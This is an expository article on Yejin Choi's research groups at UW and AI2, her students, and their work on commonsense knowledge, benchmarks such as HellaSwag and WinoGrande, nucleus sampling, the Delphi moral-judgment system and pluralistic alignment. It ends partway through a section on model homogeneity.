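# Yejin Choi's influence through the Mosaic team, her students and her collaborators

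## Choi's lab, the Mosaic group and who belonged to them

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist and professor at Stanford University, works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. In 2022 she won a MacArthur Fellowship for her work on giving computers common sense. Most of that work came from two groups she ran at the same time in Seattle. Xlab was her lab of doctoral students and postdocs at the University of Washington (UW). Mosaic was a research team on machine common sense at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Dozens of researchers worked in one or both groups, and many now run their own labs.

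### Career and early work

Choi grew up in South Korea and earned her first degree, in computer science and engineering, at Seoul National University. Around 2000 she became a software developer at Microsoft in Seattle, a job she left for a doctorate at Cornell University under Claire Cardie. Many people advised her to avoid her chosen field, she recalled in *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). She then worked at Stony Brook University in New York before moving to UW, where she spent ten years. From 2018 she also held a post at AI2.

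Choi left UW and AI2 at the same time in 2024. In a farewell note quoted in part by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, she told colleagues that she had to see a different world "even if it turns out to be a mistake". She went first to the chip maker NVIDIA as a senior director. Stanford HAI (2025) announced her professorship in January of that year, while she still held the NVIDIA job. A later speaker biography from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, lists her as a Distinguished Scientist at NVIDIA alongside the Stanford chair. She now also works at the company Noeri.

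Choi's interest in what people leave unsaid predates any of the Seattle work on common sense. In 2011 she, Myle Ott, Cardie and the communication researcher Jeffrey Hancock published a paper on fake product reviews. People who write fake reviews don't admit to it, so the evidence has to come from how they word them. Choi told Stanford HAI that pronouns and the balance of nouns against adverbs turned out to be very good clues. Ten years later, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society, gave the paper a test-of-time award.

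In 2013 Choi and three of her doctoral students produced a connotation lexicon, a word list that records the feeling a word carries beyond its literal meaning. For example, "thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same person, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. Choi later extended the idea from single words to actions and events, covering why someone did something and how it made other people feel. On her old UW page she described the common thread as the ability to "read between the lines".

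She also traces the interest to her childhood. As a girl she entered a competition for flying wooden airplanes, and one of the organisers questioned whether girls should take part. She told Stanford HAI that growing up with norms like that shaped what she chose to study. The dates make it less likely that she is reading the interest back into her career, since both papers came out at least five years before AI2 put her in charge of a common-sense project.

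### What common sense meant, and why machines lacked it

In *How to Advance Commonsense Artificial Intelligence* (Birchard, 2019), Choi defined common sense as the basic practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations that most people share. Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions about these situations and the people in them. For example, we can expect food to spoil if we forget to close the fridge door, and we can infer why a guest keeps looking at the clock.

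Her second example is that a bicycle lock is a better tool than a teddy bear for breaking a window. Everybody knows this, so hardly anybody writes it down. A language model is a program that learns from text to predict which words come next. After "she left the fridge open all night, so the milk had", for example, it should give a high probability to "spoiled". If writers skip the obvious, a program that learns only from their writing may never learn it. That was a reasonable worry about the systems of 2019, but today's models answer the window question easily.

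To test a system for common sense, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which they can compare systems. The window question could be one item, with the lock and the teddy bear as the two options. A system's score would be the share of items it gets right.

The other recurring idea in Choi's later work is alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend and in line with their values. For example, a well-aligned assistant asked for a funny wedding speech leaves out the groom's first divorce, even though the request didn't mention it. Here too, a good answer depends on something unsaid, and people from different places may disagree about what it is. Choi told Stanford HAI that working with the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas on machine moral decisions led her to pluralistic alignment, the view that a question can have several acceptable answers, whereas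 AI developers often assume only one is correct.

### Mosaic

On 28 February 2018 Paul Allen committed $125 million to AI2 over three years. According to the launch statement, PR Newswire's *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Pursue Common Sense for AI* (2018), the money would fund both the institute's existing projects and Project Alexandria, a new project on common sense. Reporters tended to leave out the existing projects. When Choi took over Alexandria later that year, GeekWire described it as an initiative "backed by $125 million". Allen gave no separate figure for Alexandria, but Choi certainly had less than the full sum to spend.

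Allen complained that AI lacked the common sense of most ten-year-olds and that early research on the problem had stalled. Oren Etzioni, then AI2's chief executive, gave the example of asking whether socks put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow. He said no system in use at the time could reliably answer a broad range of such questions. Alexandria was meant to combine research from three existing AI2 projects on machine reading, language and computer vision into one large source of knowledge. The institute also promised standard measurements of common sense, new ways to crowdsource everyday knowledge, and applications ranging from machine reading to robotics.

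Choi repeated those promises to GeekWire nearly word for word and added her own reason, that machine learning at the time produced specialized systems, such as one for speech recognition and another for translation, and none of them built up general knowledge that a different system could reuse. She wanted a representation of common sense that many systems could share. She kept her UW post, and Axios' *Yejin Choi* (2018), a March interview, already described her as a researcher at both places.

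The name Alexandria then disappears. By June 2019 Choi was senior research manager of AI2's Mosaic project, which Mols (2020), in *Giving AI common sense*, dated to 2018. Mosaic was very probably Alexandria under a new name, but this is an inference from the matching leader, year and aim. On the team's web page, *Research Projects*, AI2 describes Mosaic as "a team building machines with commonsense intelligence" and does not mention Alexandria.

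By 2019 the team had a firm technical plan. First it would collect the knowledge that people leave implicit and store it as a knowledge graph, a set of facts recorded as links between items, such as a link from "leaves the fridge open" to "the food spoils". Then it would train a neural network on the graph, to serve as an external memory for other systems. The obstacle was that even a very large collection of commonsense facts is tiny beside the text that language models train on. Choi told Birchard that her solution was to write the facts as plain sentences. "My house is bigger than me" is an odd thing to say, but anyone can understand it and judge whether it is true. It is also in ordinary English, so a model already trained on ordinary text can apply much of what it has learned. In a later essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Choi (2022) still treated this switch from formal notation to language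 as the key step. She also mentioned the Machine Common Sense programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a parallel sign of renewed interest, but did not describe it as a source of Mosaic's funding.

Mosaic had its own scientists, employed by AI2, but xlab members often worked on its projects too, so there is little point in crediting their joint work to only one of the two groups. A 2019 paper on everyday causes and effects is a fair example. Its first author, Maarten Sap, was Choi's doctoral student. His co-authors included Hannah Rashkin, another of her doctoral students; Emily Allaway, an undergraduate in the lab; and Chandra Bhagavatula, an AI2 scientist. AI2 hosted the demonstration, and UW hosted the project page.

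What became of Mosaic after Choi left is unknown. When GeekWire asked AI2 in 2024 what her departure meant for the team, the institute's representative did not answer the question. AI2's page for Mosaic is written in the present tense, but it has no date or staff list, so it does not show that the team still exists. The institute, which now spells its name with a small "i", does not mention the team in its general description of itself, Ai2's *About us*, or in Ai2's *Latest research*, where the nine posts from September to November 2025 cover open language models, climate, Earth observation and tools for scientists. No AI2 page records a closure, a merger or a new leader. These omissions suggest that Mosaic no longer exists as a named group, but they do not prove it. Some of its people certainly stayed on for a time, since in March 2026 Choi still gave AI2 as the employer of several of her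 former postdocs, including Faeze Brahman and Nouha Dziri.

### Students, postdocs, staff and co-authors

Choi's page has the fullest list of people who trained with her. In March 2026 it listed 20 former doctoral students, 24 former postdocs and 12 current doctoral students. However, the list covers xlab and leaves out several people whose names appear repeatedly on the papers. The table sorts the best-known names.

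| Person | Place in Choi's groups | Doctoral supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Maarten Sap | Doctoral student, then AI2 postdoc | Choi and Noah Smith |
| Antoine Bosselut | Doctoral student | Choi |
| Rowan Zellers | Doctoral student | Choi |
| Maxwell Forbes | Doctoral student | Choi |
| Peter West | Doctoral student | Choi |
| Liwei Jiang | Doctoral student (current in March 2026) | Choi |
| Chandra Bhagavatula | AI2 scientist | Doctorate from Northwestern University |
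| Jena Hwang | AI2 scientist on Mosaic | Martha Palmer, University of Colorado Boulder |
| Ari Holtzman | Frequent co-author who spent time in xlab | Luke Zettlemoyer |

These differences matter when judging Choi's influence. A doctoral adviser has years to shape how a student picks problems, while a scientist who arrives fully trained may influence Choi as well as be influenced by her.

Neither Bhagavatula nor Hwang was a product of Choi's lab. According to his CV, Bhagavatula joined AI2 as a research scientist in June 2016, about two years before Choi took over the common-sense work. His first projects there included a system for recommending citations. He became a senior scientist in 2019 and a lead scientist in 2023. Hwang was a linguist who had written a prize-winning dissertation and held two research jobs before she joined the team.

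Sap is harder to place because he held several positions. He lists an internship at AI2 in 2018 and 2019, during his doctorate, and then a year from 2021 as a Young Investigator, AI2's title for a postdoc. A speaker biography on the conference site Underline places him on Mosaic that year. Choi advised him jointly with Noah Smith, another UW professor of language processing, and the title page of his thesis, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (Sap, 2021), names them as co-chairs of his committee. Choi was sole chair for Forbes, who wrote *From Physical to Social Commonsense* (2021), and for West, who wrote *Hidden Capabilities and Counterintuitive Limits in Large Language Models* (2024). Smith was an ordinary member of Forbes's committee, and Zettlemoyer was on West's.

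Holtzman is the person readers of the papers are most likely to mistake for one of Choi's advisees. He wrote with her for years, but he names Zettlemoyer as his adviser. Zettlemoyer also chaired his committee, and Holtzman calls Zettlemoyer's lab his own. In the acknowledgements of *Interpretation Errors* (Holtzman, 2023), he thanks Choi for teaching him "style, theory of mind, and what research is made of", recalls his time in "the XLab" with affection, and counts Bhagavatula among his mentors.

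Joint supervision is common in Choi's lab, which makes credit even harder to assign. Of the 12 doctoral students on her page in March 2026, seven had a co-adviser. Smith co-advised Alisa Liu, and Yulia Tsvetkov, a UW professor, co-advised Melanie Sclar. Most of the other five co-advisers were at Stanford. Choi lists no co-advisers for former students, even those who had one. Sap's entry omits Smith, and the entry for Eunsol Choi, who finished in 2019, omits Zettlemoyer.

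That gap makes the roles of two of her closest colleagues uncertain. Ali Farhadi, a UW professor of computer vision who later became AI2's chief executive, co-wrote with Choi at least seven papers that Zellers led between 2019 and 2022. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, also at UW, wrote repeatedly with Choi and her student Jiacheng Liu. Such repeated co-authorship often means that two professors were supervising a student together, but it does not establish a formal role, and the papers are the only evidence here for either colleague. It is safer to describe them as senior collaborators who probably did some of the advising.

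## Common sense and text generation, 2018 to 2022

Under Mosaic's plan, Maarten Sap led the collection of everyday knowledge and Antoine Bosselut led the training of a neural network on it. Rowan Zellers and the AI2 scientist Keisuke Sakaguchi built tests of common sense, and Ari Holtzman found a better way to generate readable text with a language model. Peter West later used a large model to collect everyday knowledge.

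### ATOMIC

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, built a knowledge graph of everyday events and what goes with them. Each entry is a triple, made up of an event, a type of relation and an inference. PersonX and PersonY stand for any two people. For the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the graph includes these entries:

| Question | Name of the relation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
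| Why did X do it? | xIntent | X wanted to be nice |
| How does X feel afterwards? | xReact | X will feel good |
| How does Y feel? | oReact | Y will feel flattered |
| What will X want to do next? | xWant | X will want to chat with Y |
| What effect does it have on Y? | oEffect | Y will smile |
| What will Y want to do next? | oWant | Y will compliment X back |
| What is X like? | xAttr | X is caring |

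The other two of ATOMIC's nine relations cover what X has to do beforehand (xNeed) and what happens to X as a result (xEffect). If X makes Y's coffee, for example, X first needs to put coffee in the filter, and afterwards X gets thanked. Older collections of common sense mostly recorded what things are, such as that a poodle is a dog, and had much less on why people do things and how others react.

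The team took 24,313 short events from stories, books and lists of common phrases, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to answer questions about them in their own words. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers. Sap and colleagues asked people instead of extracting facts from existing text because writers leave out obvious facts. They collected 877,108 triples. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of the entries valid.

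Some of that disagreement may come from differences in what people find normal. *ATOMIC* did not address these differences, but researchers elsewhere soon did, and *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) started from ATOMIC.

### COMET

A fixed list will always miss some events, so in *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) set out to build a model that could produce ATOMIC-style inferences about events nobody had written down. They started with GPT, a language model OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on ATOMIC's triples.

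The model reads the event and the relation and has to produce the inference one word at a time. For example, it reads "PersonX goes to the mall" and the code for X's intention, and the right answer is "to buy clothes". Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −Σ log P(word | everything before it)

The sum covers only the words of the inference, not those of the event, so training teaches the model only to predict the inference. If the model gives "clothes" a high probability after "to buy", the loss is small. After training, the researchers tested the model on events that were not in its training data.

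When COMET gave one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at each step, crowd workers accepted 77.5% of its answers, compared with 86.2% of ATOMIC's own entries. When it gave ten answers per question, they accepted 56.5%. Workers accepted 92.2% of single answers about how X would feel, but only 53.0% of those about what would happen to X. Feelings are probably easier because a word like "happy" fits so many events.

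The best of Sap's earlier models had scored 47.9% on the ten-answer version. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a copy of COMET without GPT's earlier training on ordinary text, and it scored 49.5%. So about seven of the 8.5 points that COMET gained came from that earlier training. This fits poorly with the project's premise that ordinary text leaves common sense out.

### HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

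In 2018 Zellers, Choi and others released SWAG, a test in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. People scored 88% and the best models scored below 60%. Google's language model BERT then scored over 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT had done so well on SWAG. When they trained it on the endings alone, without the captions, it still scored 74.8%, where guessing gives 25%. A weak language model had generated SWAG's wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise that model's style.

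Their replacement, HellaSwag, used a better writer and a stronger version of adversarial filtering, the method Zellers had introduced with SWAG. It works like this:

1. Take a real passage, from a video caption or the how-to site WikiHow, together with its real ending.
2. Have a language model write many wrong endings. For HellaSwag this was GPT.
3. Split the questions at random into two sets. On one set, train a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones. For HellaSwag this was BERT.
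4. Run the classifier on the other set and replace the wrong endings it catches easily.
5. Make a new random split, train a fresh classifier and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
6. Have people throw out any "wrong" ending that actually makes sense.

The last step is needed because a sensible ending will also fool the classifier. Zellers and colleagues finished with 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6%, and BERT-Large, the best model they tried, scored 47.3%.

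### WinoGrande

WinoGrande was based on an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the task is to say what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer switches from the trophy to the suitcase. Experts had written only 273 such items, and by 2019 models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the test.

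For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues had crowd workers write tens of thousands of new Winograd-style problems. The workers' wording left clues to the answers. In one item, William can only climb beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, "because he was very weak". A model can correctly choose William by matching the negative word "weak" to the person described negatively, without knowing anything about climbing.

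HellaSwag's method could not fix this, because the two options are names from the sentence and there is nothing to rewrite. So the team wrote AFLite, an algorithm that deletes whole questions. A language model called RoBERTa first turns each question into a list of numbers. Then 64 very simple classifiers each train on a random 10,000 questions and guess the answers to the rest. Each question gets a score:

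score = correct guesses ÷ all guesses

In each round, AFLite deletes up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 0.75. It stops when fewer than 500 qualify. The reasoning is that these classifiers are too simple to work out an answer, so a question they keep getting right probably contains a giveaway. AFLite removed the climbing item but kept one about Robert waking at nine and Samuel at six, since working out who had less time before school takes some knowledge of clocks.

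The filter kept 12,282 of 43,972 questions. People scored 94.0% on the test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected, but it did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions.

Ronan Le Bras led a follow-up, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which applied AFLite to existing datasets. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on the order of events from outside the group, used AFLite as a comparison method.

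### Nucleus sampling

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a rule then picks one. Always picking the most likely word works badly for stories and other open-ended writing. When Holtzman, Buys and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), about 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop. The rate was 29% with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, and 0.3% in human text.

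Picking each word at random according to the probabilities causes a different problem, because thousands of unsuitable words have tiny probabilities that add up. If there is a 2% chance of picking one of them at each step, a 200-word passage has a 98% chance of containing at least one, and one strange word can make the text after it go wrong too.

Nucleus sampling cuts these words off. It sorts the words by probability, keeps the likeliest ones until their total reaches a threshold p, and drops everything else. Suppose p is 0.75 and a model has these (invented) probabilities after "she left the fridge open all night, so the milk had":

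| Next word | Probability | Running total | Kept? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoiled | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| soured | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.250 |
| turned | 0.10 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.125 |
| gone | 0.09 | 0.89 | No | 0 |
| frozen | 0.06 | 0.95 | No | 0 |
| vanished | 0.03 | 0.98 | No | 0 |
| voted | 0.02 | 1.00 | No | 0 |

The probabilities of the first two words add up to only 0.70, so the method also keeps "turned". The three probabilities now total 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 makes them add up to 1. The computer then picks one of the three words at random, using the new probabilities.

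An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of words. With k set to 3, it would give the same result here. But after "my favourite animal is the", dozens of words are reasonable, and top-k would still allow only three. Nucleus sampling would keep adding animals until their combined probability reached 0.75.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on a score that combines human ratings with a statistical measure of variety. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and unrestricted random sampling 0.67. Top-k scored 0.94 with k set to 640, so nucleus sampling had a small advantage over a well-tuned version of the older method. With the more usual setting of 40, top-k scored 0.19.

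"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" also suggested why the text a language model rates most probable reads so badly. People avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable words. The same habit had made ATOMIC seem necessary, because it leaves much of common sense unwritten.

Nucleus sampling is probably the group's most widely used invention. Developers who build on commercial models know it as the "top-p" setting. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their `top_p` parameter as nucleus sampling, as does Cohere in its *Top-k & Top-p*. Course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* call it "by far the most popular truncation method" and cite Holtzman's paper. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later worked out some of the theory in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that methods which drop words below a probability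 threshold can guarantee that every word they pick could really occur there. One of them worked at AI2, so the interest did not come entirely from outside.

Some newer models no longer let customers change `top_p`. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default value, and according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can do the same. The company may still use nucleus sampling internally.

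### Symbolic knowledge distillation

By 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write plausible everyday inferences. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues used it to replace the crowd workers. Distillation normally means training a small model to copy a large model's probabilities, but their version passes the knowledge on as sentences, which people can read and check.

The team prompted GPT-3 with sample events from ATOMIC's 2020 edition, and it generated 165,000 more. For each event, it then generated ten inferences for each of seven relations, such as what the person needed beforehand or what might get in the way. The team used nucleus sampling for the inferences, with p at 0.9. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.5 million triples. They estimated the cost at $6,000, compared with $40,000 for roughly 600,000 comparable human-written triples.

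Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's raw triples, compared with 86.8% of the human-written ones. So the team had people judge 10,000 of GPT-3's triples and trained a second model, the critic, to predict their judgments. The critic caught mistakes such as the inference that a man who can't find his shirt is wearing a shirt. At its strictest setting, it kept 2.5 million triples, and raters accepted 96.4% of those.

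Finally, West and colleagues trained a model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size on the filtered triples. Raters accepted 87.5% of its answers on events from the human-written test set, compared with 81.5% for a COMET model trained on the human-written triples and 73.3% for GPT-3.

It is surprising that the student outperformed its teacher, and the critic's filtering explains only part of the difference. A student trained on the unfiltered triples scored 78.4%, still about five points above GPT-3. West and colleagues thought that training on this one narrow task might have helped, but they left the question open. They also tested only seven kinds of causal inference, so the result does not show that the method works for other knowledge, such as knowledge about physical objects.

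### Do the tests measure common sense?

Both tests spread well beyond the group. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included HellaSwag, and so did the reports on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and AI2's OLMo 3. For WinoGrande, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists developer-reported scores of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4. The frontier models of late 2026 are several generations ahead of these and so much stronger that neither test is likely to distinguish one from another.

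Researchers had doubted this kind of test from the start. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) asked whether high scores on SWAG and the Winograd challenge showed that a system had common sense. The most thorough criticism of HellaSwag came from Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, first released as *What the HellaSwag?*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with human ones. In 68.6% of the questions, at least one wrong ending had a typo or grammatical mistake, and in 85.1% at least one contained something absurd, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". They also found that 8% of the questions had more than one correct answer.

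Chizhov and colleagues then tested HellaSwag the way Zellers had tested SWAG, by hiding the passage and showing models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, and all ten models they compared got 18% of the questions right without seeing the passage.

The 68% figure overstates the test's weakness, because it also counts wrong answers that stayed wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, their results work out at 92% correct with the passage and 70% without it, when the model could compare all four endings. A version of OLMo 2 of the same size dropped from 86% to 50%. The passage clearly helps, but a model that scores 70% without it is not using common sense to do so, and HellaSwag's total score combines that ability with common sense. The filtering is partly responsible, because it selected GPT-written endings that fooled the BERT of 2019,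 and newer models can more easily recognize them as nonsense.

WinoGrande did better on this check. Without the sentence, Google's Gemma 3 scored 49.8%, no better than guessing, but such a score is almost guaranteed when the options are just two names. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) found a more serious problem, which is that many of the filtered questions break the rules for a Winograd item. It also reported that a system from a project led by Nicholas Lourie, one of ATOMIC's authors, had reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

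### Did scale make the hand-built resources unnecessary?

A blunter objection to ATOMIC is that larger models learned common sense from ordinary text, so nobody needed to write it down. The group's own results support this. Most of COMET's improvement came from GPT's general training, and West found that GPT-3 plus a critic could produce better triples than people did, for less money. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples, whereas RoBERTa needed 41,000 to reach 79.1%.

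With Zellers, Choi argued that beating a dataset is different from solving the task behind it. They wanted researchers to keep building harder versions and to call the task solved only when they could no longer make one that models fail. This was a good argument in 2019, when changing the model that wrote the wrong answers was enough to lower BERT's score from 86% to 47%. It is much weaker now that models handle most everyday questions without trouble.

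The second answer is West's result that a small model trained on carefully chosen data beat GPT-3 by 14 points, so size was not the only thing that mattered. But I think this supports filtering rather than writing facts by hand.

The objection is mostly right about the hand-written facts, and the group had largely accepted it by 2021. However, West's team still took its relations and sample events from ATOMIC, and still needed people to judge 10,000 answers before the critic could work.

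## From social norms to pluralistic alignment, 2020 to 2026

ATOMIC recorded why people do things and how others react, but not whether people approve. Maxwell Forbes, one of Choi's doctoral students, led the project that collected those judgments.

### Social Chemistry 101

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gathered 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from a collection of very short stories and from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers then wrote rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining good conduct to a five-year-old. "Punching a friend who stole from me" has these four:

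| Rule of thumb | Who should follow it |
|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person. | The narrator |
| People should not steal from others. | The friend |
| It is bad to betray a friend. | The friend |
| It is OK to want to take revenge. | The narrator |

The second column shows one of 12 kinds of label. Workers also marked how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much pressure people feel to do or avoid it, and how many people would probably agree with the judgment. In one analysis, Forbes and colleagues multiplied the judgment, rated from −2 to 2, by the agreement, rated from 0 to 4. An action judged very bad scores −8 if nearly everyone would agree, but might score −2 if few people would.

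The finished dataset has 292,000 rules. Forbes and colleagues presented them as a description of what people in English-speaking North America think, and did not claim that the rules were correct.

### Delphi

Liwei Jiang, another of Choi's doctoral students, led the next project, Delphi, a system that gives a moral judgment on any situation a user types in. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples that they combined from five datasets.

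About 87% of the examples came from Social Chemistry. The team got this many examples from its 292,000 rules by reusing them in several forms. A rule about changing plans could appear as a statement, as a question and with a situation added. The team also reversed rules, so that Delphi would learn to disagree with "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". It took the action, the situation and the judgment from each rule. The fields it lists do not include the workers' estimates of how many people would agree, so Delphi learned the judgments but not which ones were controversial.

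The team started from Unicorn, a model from Nicholas Lourie's project that had already been trained on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and other tests of common sense. The work on norms drew on people and methods from the work on common sense, but the common-sense training itself helped little. Accuracy at separating bad actions from acceptable ones was 93.5% with that training and 93.3% without it.

Crowd workers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's written answers, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3 when its prompt included 30 examples. Jiang and colleagues gave more prominence to GPT-3's score of 60.2% with no examples, but that number averages automatic scores instead of human ratings. Delphi scored 88.7% on 259 situations the team wrote by hand, and the better version of GPT-3 scored 75.4%. Many of the situations tested whether a judgment changes with context. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear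 to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

All these scores measure agreement with crowd workers. They show that Delphi was good at predicting common opinion, a narrower skill than the word "morality" in the paper's title suggests.

### The public demo

AI2 put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit to offer dubious moral advice* (2021). Visitors soon found that Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, and that it rated being a white man "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman, as Dazed's *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported. The second answer probably came from a mode that compared two actions, which the team later said was not an intended use.

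Other answers were just strange. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking Delphi about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi answered that spending $15,000 or even $15 million was fine, but that $15 billion was wasteful. AI2 added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards added three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking a question.

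It also updated the system, which then rejected the genocide question as visitors had worded it. But the revised paper reports a very similar failure, in which the system judged "performing genocide" wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues explained that words that usually accompany good actions could flip a judgment. Small changes in numbers could too. For example, the system judged practising the drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm.

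To look for bias more systematically, the team paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asked Delphi whether each group had each right. Its answers did not affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in 6.1% of those about economic groups such as poor or homeless people. The team then collected people's corrections to Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the demo and trained a new version, which cut the overall rate to 0.68%. For this version, the team kept conflicting answers from different annotators.

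### Can a crowd's judgments count as ethics?

Zeerak Talat and co-authors raised a more basic objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021): a model trained to predict crowd workers' judgments can at best reproduce the results of polling those workers. Better data would make the results more accurate but would not give the model a general sense of right and wrong. They also argued that conflicting judgments are normal in a description of what people believe but cannot be combined into one moral standard.

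Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi only describes opinion, much as the World Values Survey reports moral views without endorsing them. This comparison is weak because a survey might report that 60% of people disapprove of something, but Delphi would only answer "it's wrong", and the user would never learn about the other 40%. The team also warned people not to use Delphi for real decisions, yet treated its judgments as a standard in an experiment where it guided another program. GPT-2 generated five possible next sentences for a story, and the team used Delphi's scores to choose which one to keep.

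Their answer on inconsistency is much better. They cited the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from many people's judgments and look for patterns in them. In 1971 he added that principles of justice should in turn correct those judgments. If ethics works this way, the initial judgments can contradict each other, because only the finished theory has to be consistent. However, Delphi mostly stops at finding patterns in people's judgments. Apart from some data chosen to reduce prejudice, nothing in it corrects them.

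Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its new authors included Taylor Sorensen of UW, who by then had led two papers on what to do when people disagree.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The Delphi team had told critics that no system trained this way could represent every viewpoint at once. It had also noticed that "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" sets a duty to be honest against a duty not to hurt people, but Delphi still had to give one verdict.

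Sorensen's first paper, *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), replaced the verdict with a list of the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. For the lie, the list could include both honesty and kindness. Human reviewers checked the lists and could tick a box if a value was missing.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues asked how an AI system should handle such disagreement and defined three kinds of pluralism. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. The table applies all three to one question, using invented survey figures.

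| Kind | What the model does | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every reasonable answer | One reply covers the case that it is wrong, the case that it is fine, and the case that it depends on how farmers treat the animals. |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a chosen perspective | Asked to answer as a committed vegetarian, it says yes and gives a vegetarian's reasons. |
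| Distributional | Matches the spread of answers in a chosen population | If 70% of people say no, 20% say yes and 10% say it depends, about 70 of 100 separate replies say no. |

These goals can conflict. The Overton reply doesn't show that one answer is far more popular than another. The distributional model gets the proportions right, but it gives each user only one view, chosen by chance. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but not for helping someone decide what to have for dinner.

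Sorensen and colleagues also warned that standard alignment training narrows the range of a model's answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare answers and trains the model to produce the ones they prefer. If 70% of raters prefer "no" as the answer to the question about meat, a model trained only to satisfy as many raters as possible will say no every time, instead of 70% of the time.

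Later measurements support the warning. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. Instruction tuning is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all ten comparisons, instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen were worse calibrated than the original models.

Spectrum Tuning proposes a remedy of the same name, a form of further training meant to keep the full range of answers available. Models trained this way had the best calibration in nine of 15 cases. They mostly only matched the original models at adapting to examples in a prompt. On tasks with free-text answers, they tied in 28 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. So most of the benefit comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary instruction tuning does.

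Replies can become more alike while each one becomes broader. An aligned model that gave the same balanced essay on meat 100 times would fail the distributional test but pass the Overton one. Eunsol Choi, a former doctoral student of Yejin Choi's, studied this shift with Thom Lake and Greg Durrett in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), sorting replies by whether they answered yes, no or both. A review of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), reports the argument that ordinary alignment fits Overton pluralism fairly well, because longer replies tend to include several perspectives.

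### Artificial Hivemind

If each company's model loses variety, the models could all converge on similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using questions that have many good answers. They took 26,070 such questions from real conversations with chatbots and ran 100 of them on more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, using nucleus sampling (the method from Holtzman's paper) with p at 0.9.

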